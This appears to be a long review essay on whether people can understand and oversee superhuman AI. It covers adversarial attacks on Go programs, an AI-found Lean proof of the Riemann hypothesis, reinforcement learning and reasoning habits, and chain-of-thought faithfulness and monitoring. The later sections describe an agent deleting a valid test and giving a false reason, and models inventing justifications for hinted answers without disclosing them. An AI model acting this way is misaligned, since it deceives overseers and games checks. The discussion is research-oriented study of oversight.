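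People understood the trick once they had seen it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs that had never played the attacker.

A superhuman program can evidently rely on a heuristic that fails badly in one kind of position, as the first ground of the objection would lead people to expect. The failure is easy to describe, and the people who built and studied these programs had millions of games to look at, but they did not describe it until another AI system found it. The programs were legible enough for people to explain a defeat afterwards, but not to predict one.

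Understanding the weakness has not been enough to remove it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against a freshly trained attacker. Most of the new attackers won with another version of the ring.

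Go also provides larger-scale evidence that people learn from superhuman play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of human play rose markedly after AlphaGo defeated the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and players began to try more moves that nobody had played before. Since a program did the rating, players could raise their scores by memorising the moves it rated highly, so better play doesn't prove better understanding. But professionals could at least make good use of the machines' play, which they had not been able to do while the machines were weaker than they were.

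### Checking a proof that nobody had read

A chess program only has to win, but mathematicians usually want a proof to explain something. When OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics as many people think it has solved chess and Go. A much more extreme example followed two months later.

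The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to a smooth formula. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step, and came with no conventional paper.

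A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had checked that the hypothesis as written in Lean was the one mathematicians meant, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that the proof was logically valid. Experts had already vetted the statement because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. To make sure nothing in the 17 million lines had changed the statement's meaning, volunteers put it in a separate file that drew only on Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem Alpöge's code proved.

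The last check depends on a small part of Lean called the kernel, which tests each step against basic logical axioms. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that on the first day of tests, all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, an Anthropic product. The checkers themselves are ordinary software, and dozens of other people had compiled the code for themselves by the next day, so the result does not rest on the proof's author checking its own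 work.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration so far that people can check a result they cannot follow. They had to understand one short statement and trust a small, well-tested program, but they did not need to know how Claude had reached the proof. The method requires a statement that defines exactly what counts as success. Mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has one for the claim that a plan will do no harm, which is the sort of claim Yudkowsky thinks people will be unable to judge.

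### From 17 million lines to 15 steps

On the day the verification came out, people knew almost nothing about why the proof worked. "We just don't know what the proof is," Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Alpöge understood only part of it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps itself. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

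Alpöge singles out one of Claude's ideas as astonishing in his announcement, which Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length. The argument imitates an older proof of a related result. That proof relies on counting how many times a quantity is zero at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude instead repeatedly applied a theta lift, which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, it proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Much like a grandmaster looking at one of AlphaZero's best moves, Alpöge had not thought of the chain himself, but he could say what it was for and afterwards even felt that its length could hardly have been anything else.

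*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide that links the proof's steps to the Lean code, soon provided a rough map of the whole argument, divided into 14 components. The overall logic is not hard to describe. If the hypothesis were false, the primes would stray too far from the smooth formula. The proof constructs long ranges of numbers, such as those from 10,000 to a million, in which a combination of sums over primes can't stray that far in one direction. It does this for ranges as far out as anyone likes, which rules out any zero on one side of a certain line, and a known symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other side. According to the guide, mathematicians understand the later stages well, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the limit on these sums, the step that uses the chains of theta lifts.

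The code also shrank quickly. By 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, had cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on the Czech technology site Root.cz. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. More than 99 percent of the original was therefore inessential. The length of an AI system's output is a poor guide to the complexity of its idea, and an overseer faced with an unreadable result may be looking mostly at padding.

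Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Rubinstein, one of its central ideas is to construct objects that must be divisible by a large number but can't be very large themselves. Number theorists have long used this kind of conflict. For example, a positive whole number smaller than 1,000 can't be divisible by 1,000. Rubinstein's steps help a specialist follow the argument, but they are far from a full proof that a specialist could verify line by line.

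Two much longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are meant to give the entire argument in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the work on both, and by the end of November no independent person had reviewed either in full, so people are relying on AI to explain what AI has done. Hubinger foresaw that overseers might work this way when he questioned the final fall in Olah's curve. A reader who doubts a step in the explanation can look up the corresponding step in the checked code, a safeguard that Christiano's vault lacks.

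In ten days of work, mathematicians went from having no explanation to having an outline. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明* quotes the number theorist Abhishek Saha, who expects that a concerted effort will produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000. The article also reports that Alpöge was joking when he said his own written version was 250,000 pages long.

### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations

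Other AI proofs have been easier to read. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results that appeared on the same day by how far mathematicians had "digested" them. The first was a proof that an idealised frictionless fluid can develop infinite speeds, which Alpöge and two colleagues had written up for human readers with heavy AI assistance. A similar proof for fluids with friction came second. People could follow its general strategy, which was to find an approximate solution by computer and then prove that an exact one lies close to it, but the paper still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last.

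The differences seem to depend at least as much on how much work people had done on the text as on how capable the AI system was. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had released a related result on fluids after spending weeks reworking arguments with significant AI input. Tao (2026) reported that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas over the phone. A non-specialist can picture the outline of the construction. It repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and each time the slower motion amplifies the ripples until they take over.

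Readers of AI proofs have also found much that they recognise. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and published a 199-page AI-written explanation. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had not managed to put together. On the second ground of the objection, we would expect models that learned from human mathematics to combine human methods in new ways, as this proof does.

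The Riemann proof may be a weaker example. At first glance, Keating thought its ingredients were completely different from those of the earlier proof. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry, two large modern theories created by people. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a deep new idea and how much was existing technique. If the shortened versions contain a concept that no mathematician had, they will be the best available test of whether people can learn an AI system's concepts in a field far richer than chess.

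Experts can also come to understand an AI's proof within weeks. OpenAI's October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied it closely with several leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with help from the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra. By early November Moshkovitz had given two whiteboard talks on the proof and was about to give them again. Explaining a construction to an audience at a whiteboard requires more understanding than confirming that software accepts it. But OpenAI released 377 results in October, and few are likely to get the attention of so many leading specialists.

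### When the explanation doesn't match the proof

A readable explanation can mislead readers, who may assume that it describes the proof that passed the check. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof of its September result on fluids. According to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the two proofs don't correspond, so the success of the Lean proof is no evidence that the written one is right.

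Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 had a similar fault. Mathematicians can detect a mismatch by comparing the written proof with the Lean code, which is a complete record of an argument, but a chain of thought comes with no such record. Alpöge's release avoided the problem by including no written proof at all.

Mathematics written by people isn't always easier to judge. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo attempts, without AI, to prove an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. These findings need checking too, since AI models often raise serious-sounding objections to errors that are easy to fix. A specialist could therefore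 read all of Masullo's draft and still not know whether it was right, whereas Alpöge's code was known to be right even though nobody had read it through.

### Whether a checked result needs to be understood

Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), replied that Conrad was thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. That is no longer true, and Calegari saw no sense in throwing a correct proof away. Alpöge had in effect found the right book in an enormous library, and other people could start to read it.

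A commenter under Calegari's post compared the situation with the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof so long that, in the commenter's view, nobody understands all of it. Mathematicians accept it anyway. The comparison is imperfect because each part of that proof had human authors who could answer questions about it, while some parts of the Riemann proof had none.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Conrad and argue that a text which gives people no insight isn't a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Whatever people call the 17 million lines, they establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had already built a large body of work on the assumption that it was, and that work is now secure even if no one ever understands why the hypothesis is true.

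A stronger argument for understanding is that it helps people do further work. Saha points out that mathematicians who understand a proof can extend it, find new conjectures and open new fields. A bare certificate doesn't help them do any of this. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the exponential time hypothesis, made a similar point after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved it. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he says that the thinking behind a solution is often worth more than the solution, and that the closest people can now get to that thinking is access to the model itself. An overseer is in much the same position, because knowing the method behind one answer might help in judging the next, while knowing only that the answer is correct helps little.

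In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting the proof, which means explaining it, reviewing it and finding the "right proof". If AI systems keep producing hundreds of results, the number of people able to do this work will limit how much of the new mathematics anyone understands. Impagliazzo doubts that even this work will remain a human job for long.

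### Radio chips that engineers can test but not explain

Engineering has no equivalent of Lean, but engineers can test a design by measuring how it performs. In work published in 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used AI to design parts of wireless chips. Engineers normally start with a small set of metal shapes whose behaviour they understand, then adjust the dimensions. The researchers instead trained a network to predict how almost any pattern of tiny metal squares would affect a high-frequency signal. A search program then tried large numbers of patterns until it found one with the required properties.

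The resulting shapes look random. Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them, although the designs can work better than conventional ones. The researchers simulated the designs, built some of the chips and measured how they performed, so the claim that they work doesn't depend on trusting the network.

The equations that govern electric and magnetic fields have been known since the 19th century, and a computer can use them to calculate what any given pattern will do. But engineers lack a shorter explanation of what each part of the pattern does. Without one, they can't easily predict the effect of a change, such as moving a neighbouring component, and have to run the simulation again. An overseer who can work out a system's next action only by running a copy of the system has the same difficulty.

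Measurements also cover only the properties that someone chose to test. If engineers specify how strongly a circuit should amplify certain frequencies, nothing in the search rules out a pattern that misbehaves at frequencies they left out. An experienced engineer might suspect such a fault from the shape of a conventional design, but would have to think of the right test in advance to catch it in a random-looking one. Hindustan Times makes a related point about medicine and materials science, where AI systems may give answers that nobody can explain and no software can certify. A drug trial can establish that a compound lowers blood pressure in the patients who took it, but doctors who don't know how it does so have less to go on when deciding who else can take it safely.

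## Comparisons of language models with people

AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, but a language model's training starts with human text. The second reason for the objection is that such a model learns human strategies, which people can recognise. Christiano suggested that it might even learn much of how to think by predicting people's words. Some researchers have tested this by looking for the origins of models' reasoning habits. Others have asked whether people can predict what a model will get right, which they may be unable to do even if the model reasons much as they do.

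### Where checking and backtracking come from

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models played poorly at first. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

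The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for four habits of skilled human problem-solvers: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's scores rose as it checked and backtracked more. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that already appears in some successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

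To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama, which had lacked the habits, on Countdown examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well, while examples padded to the same length with filler did not help.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the pretraining text. They searched a collection of mathematical web pages for these habits and found them uncommon even there. They had a larger Qwen model turn the pages that showed the habits into worked problems, then continued Llama's pretraining on the result. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama matched Qwen, while a version trained on pages without the habits improved little. This is good evidence that a model can get its reasoning habits from human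 text, although an AI model had rewritten that text. The experiment doesn't show where Qwen's own habits came from.

A model can also keep a habit but make it harder to see. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A reader could still guess that the model was checking each attempt, but could no longer read the results of those checks.

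### Many attempts at the same problem

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens existing habits, the base model, the version from before that training, should occasionally solve the same problems as the trained model. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets two of ten attempts at a problem right, its pass@1 is 20 percent. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so its pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

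Now imagine a test of ten problems. On any attempt, the base model has a 10 percent chance of solving each one. Reinforcement learning produces a model that solves six of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other four. The average pass@k for each model would be:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
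| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of unseen competition problems that a Qwen model solved in one attempt from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

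A model might guess the answer if given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning for the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time did not create new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend what it could solve.

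Two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose better among solutions it can already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model's most likely answer got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught a model to solve problems both forwards and backwards. At first it chose between the methods at random, but reinforcement learning taught it which to use for each kind of problem.

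Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they were trained from, which could already reason at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing before the token limit or from being right more consistently. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points to its score on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even this gain may be partly luck. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5 percent of these successes held up.

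These results would help an overseer who could learn a model's strategies by studying its base model. But pass@k counts correct answers, and a correct answer may come from a method no person would use. And no one can read hundreds of attempts at every problem to find the one that training will later strengthen.

Small changes to a model's output can also matter a great deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to AIME problems, but substituted the choice of a model trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent. Most of the remaining benefit came from later choices, which the researchers could not reproduce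 with simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait". Someone who knew the base model well would recognise almost all of the text, but might not foresee the few choices that led to the right answer.

### Whether longer training adds new strategies

The main evidence on the other side came from *ProRL* (2025), in which researchers at the chip company Nvidia and elsewhere continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts.

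Four of the eight people who wrote *ProRL* later worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared the second ProRL model with its base model on about 3,400 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. On hard puzzles about colouring the points of a network, the trained model succeeded on the first attempt 96 percent of the time and the base model 12 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle.

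On a few kinds of puzzle, though, the ProRL models kept their lead however many attempts the researchers allowed. So reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, though it more often makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training narrows this range and prolonged training widens it. The ProRL models' losses suggest that long training alone doesn't guarantee a wider range.

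The dispute is partly about what it means for a base model to lack a strategy. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any solution. But if it would produce a particular solution only once in a trillion attempts, training that makes the solution common has, for an overseer's purposes, created a new strategy.

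Another reason ordinary reinforcement learning stays close to what a model can already do is that the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. The usual procedure compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens what led to the better ones, but failed attempts all score zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher model for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. After three rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new strategies came from another AI system, so a model can acquire methods that are one step removed from any human author.

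### New strategies made from familiar steps

It is hard to show that a strategy is new when nobody knows everything in a model's pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. They trained a small transformer on a puzzle about shortening strings of letters. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text showed only single steps of this kind.

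In the next stage, the model received a reward only for ending with the right letter, and many problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the token limit. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused these combinations across problems.

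Most of the combined steps were valid, although the reward did not require this. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate all of its own successful attempts, it also copied many invalid shortcuts from them. Models whose pretraining text rarely showed several shortening steps in a row did not reliably learn to combine them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the circuits that were too long to simplify step by step, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts, using at least one valid combined step every time. It also usually succeeded in applying a combination it had never needed during training.

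These new strategies combined familiar parts, like the chunks that Chase and Simon found in chess masters' memories. The researchers could check every strategy because they knew all the rules of the puzzle, but an overseer has no complete list of rules for law or biology. Combining parts also let the model write down fewer steps, which the token limit rewarded. Reinforcement learning can thus build on human methods and still leave a reader with fewer steps to follow.

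### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually show a model worked examples of good reasoning before they start rewarding it for results. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward favoured a particular method of reasoning.

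The model still learned to reconsider its work and try alternatives, and its answers grew longer as training went on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces a well-known passage in which the model interrupts a solution, writes "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts to re-evaluate its steps. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found such reflection in the base models of similar systems, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing habit common rather than created a new one.

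R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), attributes the switching to a base model trained on several languages, especially English and Chinese. People mostly keep to one language because their readers need them to. A program checked R1-Zero's answers and no reader had to follow its reasoning, so the model kept the human vocabulary from pretraining but lost some of the conventions that make writing easy to follow.

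DeepSeek restored these conventions in its next model, DeepSeek-R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that some of these examples were R1-Zero outputs corrected by human annotators, and that DeepSeek then rewarded the model for not mixing languages. R1's reasoning was therefore readable partly because its developers chose to make it so, and another developer could choose differently.

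R1-Zero is only a partial test of what happens without human guidance, because its base model had learned from an enormous amount of human text, which gave it much more human help than AlphaZero had. Its mixing of English and Chinese is also a mild problem compared with unreadable reasoning, since a bilingual reader can still follow it.

### Guessing what a model will get right

People judge what others can do from a few examples. Someone who hears a colleague explain a difficult point of physics will trust that colleague with simple arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, a 2024 paper by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, studied whether such judgements work for language models. The researchers showed people how a person or a model had answered one question and asked whether the same person or model would get another one right. They collected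 about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task.

The participants were much better at predicting people than at predicting models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan also found that, when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. People had seen it answer other questions well, so they trusted it with ones it got wrong.

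*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature in 2024 by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, compared earlier and later models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT models. Questions that people found harder were generally harder for the models too. But even on the easiest questions, the later models were not reliably correct, and people did not reliably notice the mistakes. On hard questions, the later models avoided answering less often than the earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers often missed the errors.

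Those models are now several generations old, and current ones are far more accurate. The difficulty of a problem for people still gives some indication of whether a model can solve it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's results with human solving times on a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The model's success rate fell to about half on puzzles that took the fastest person roughly 2.7 hours.

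Small changes in the wording of an easy question can still change whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded questions from several standard tests. On school-level word problems, the typical model answered about 94 percent correctly, but it missed at least one other version of 18 percent of the questions it got right in their original wording. It also solved 64 percent of the problems it had originally failed once they were reworded. An overseer may therefore learn less about ability from a model's single answer, right or wrong, than from a person's.

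### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that a wrong answer would seem absurd from a system known for much harder work.

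On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions and required a model to be consistently right across versions and repeated tries. By this standard, the five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best reached 92.4 percent. All five could answer at least one version in each family within four tries, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them every time.

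Some drop is inevitable under a stricter standard. A model that is right 97 percent of the time on each of four independent tries will get all four right only about 89 percent of the time:

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

The researchers also selected questions that models get wrong, so the scores don't show how often a model makes such mistakes in ordinary use. They didn't ask people to predict which questions the models would fail. But they chose questions on which failure would be surprising, and even the best models failed some.

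Questions about what is visible in an image accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols. Longer reasoning in words can't easily make up for details that the model missed in the image.

### Human methods without human patterns of failure

People can judge what others are able to do because human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who can follow a proof in number theory can also count mugs, because they learned to see and count long before they studied proofs. A language model can learn methods of proof from text without first acquiring these basic skills. Its reasoning about a hard problem may therefore look entirely human, even though it makes mistakes that no person who knew the same methods would make.

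Shared methods help an overseer follow written reasoning, because a reader who knows what backtracking is will recognise it in a model's solution. If AI systems also failed in the ways people do, overseers could better decide what to check. A senior engineer reviewing a colleague's work can concentrate on the difficult parts and assume that the simple ones are right. An engineer who reviewed an AI system's design the same way might approve it after checking the most demanding calculations, and miss that the system had misread a number on the original drawing.

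People can learn a model's pattern of failure by testing it, as Go players did when they learned how to trap KataGo. An overseer who has seen the results of Humanity's First Exam knows to double-check anything that depends on an image. But this knowledge comes from testing particular models and may not apply to the next one. Kelly and colleagues wrote their starting questions in May and June 2026 around mistakes that models were making then. By November the best models answered nearly all of the questions correctly on a single try, so overseers will need new questions to find out where later models fail.

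## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A reader can recognise familiar methods in a model's chain of thought and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described the schoolbook method after adding 36 and 59 a different way. Some researchers test whether a model's text reports what influenced its answer, and others test whether an overseer who reads the text catches more misbehaviour than one who sees only the model's actions.

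### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reports what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the model shows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it more broadly, also counting the system's outputs and any other available evidence.

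Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a weak monitor may miss something that a better one would catch in the same text. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), overseers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful and still help an overseer. Suppose an AI agent is repairing a program, and one of the program's automatic tests keeps failing. The agent writes that the test is out of date and that it will delete the test. In fact the test is current, and the agent deletes it because training rewarded the agent whenever no test failed. The text is unfaithful because the stated reason isn't the real one. But an overseer who reads it can stop the deletion and check whether the test is out of date. Reasoning could also be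 faithful but unhelpful, if it recorded every step accurately in a private shorthand that humans couldn't understand.

### How the hint experiment works

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they add a cause and see whether the model reports it. Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and concluded that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the procedure in detail and criticises what other researchers have concluded from it.

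Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again with a hint toward another option, chosen at random, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested option, because there the hint seems to have changed the answer. They then count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

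For example, a model might say that an apple floats in water because it contains a lot of air. After a hint that a professor thinks the apple sinks, the model might agree and write that apples are denser than water. If it doesn't mention the professor, researchers count its reasoning as unfaithful.

The percentage that researchers report covers only the answers that switched. If a hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200, the model's score is 25 percent.

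In April 2025 Anthropic published results for two models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason readably, but R1's written reasoning could still leave out something that had changed the answer.

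Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up justifications for those answers without mentioning that they had taken a shortcut. This is worse for an overseer than an omission, because a reader who notices a gap in the reasoning may look for what is missing, but one who is convinced by a false argument has less reason to look further.

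### What a missing mention can show

The experimenters know one thing that changed the model's answer, which they rarely know in ordinary use, so a low score is good evidence that the model doesn't reliably report what influences it. A high score would be weaker evidence of faithfulness because, as Zaman and Srivastava point out, a model may mention a hint only when it compares the hint at the end with a conclusion it reached without using it.

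The hints are also unusually easy to use. A model can copy a suggested answer without intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to mention the hint, although it may tend to. A low score for simple hints is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could leave out the main steps of a long plan.

Someone also has to decide whether a text mentions the hint, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge against their own reading and found that it agreed with them 80 percent of the time. But only 36 percent of the texts that it marked as mentioning the hint really did, and it found only 31 percent of the texts that did. The two errors nearly cancel out in the total. If the judge marks 100 texts, 36 of them are correct, and those 36 are 31 percent of all the real mentions, so there are about 116 real mentions:

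36 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 116

If the texts they checked were typical, their overall rates are roughly right, but the judge's verdict on any one text is unreliable. This matters because many of their later tests use only texts the judge said did not mention the hint. They repeated two of those tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

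In a July 2026 paper at the language-technology conference ACL, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint experiment does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A transformer does many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words, so any readable account must leave out some influences. The influences it does include may still have contributed to the answer.

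They began by reproducing the usual result with three models of about three to eight billion weights. Besides the professor's opinion, they tried putting the answer in the question's metadata (descriptive code attached to the text). In another version, they placed black squares beside the right options in a few worked examples and beside the suggested option in the question. In at least 80 percent of the cases where the answer switched, the reasoning did not mention the hint. When the hint was the metadata or the black squares, the reasoning almost never mentioned it.

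They then ran two other tests on the reasoning that omitted the hint. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and counted the original text as faithful if the answer changed. By this measure, more than 20 percent of the texts were faithful in many combinations of model, task and hint, and 60 percent were faithful when they gave Llama-3.2-3B the black squares as a hint.

For the other test, they retrained the model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time and asked it to answer again without a chain of thought. They counted the text as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test passed, whatever the task or hint. Gemma 3 4B did better than the Llama models when they removed its text but worse when they made it forget steps, so different tests can rank the same models differently.

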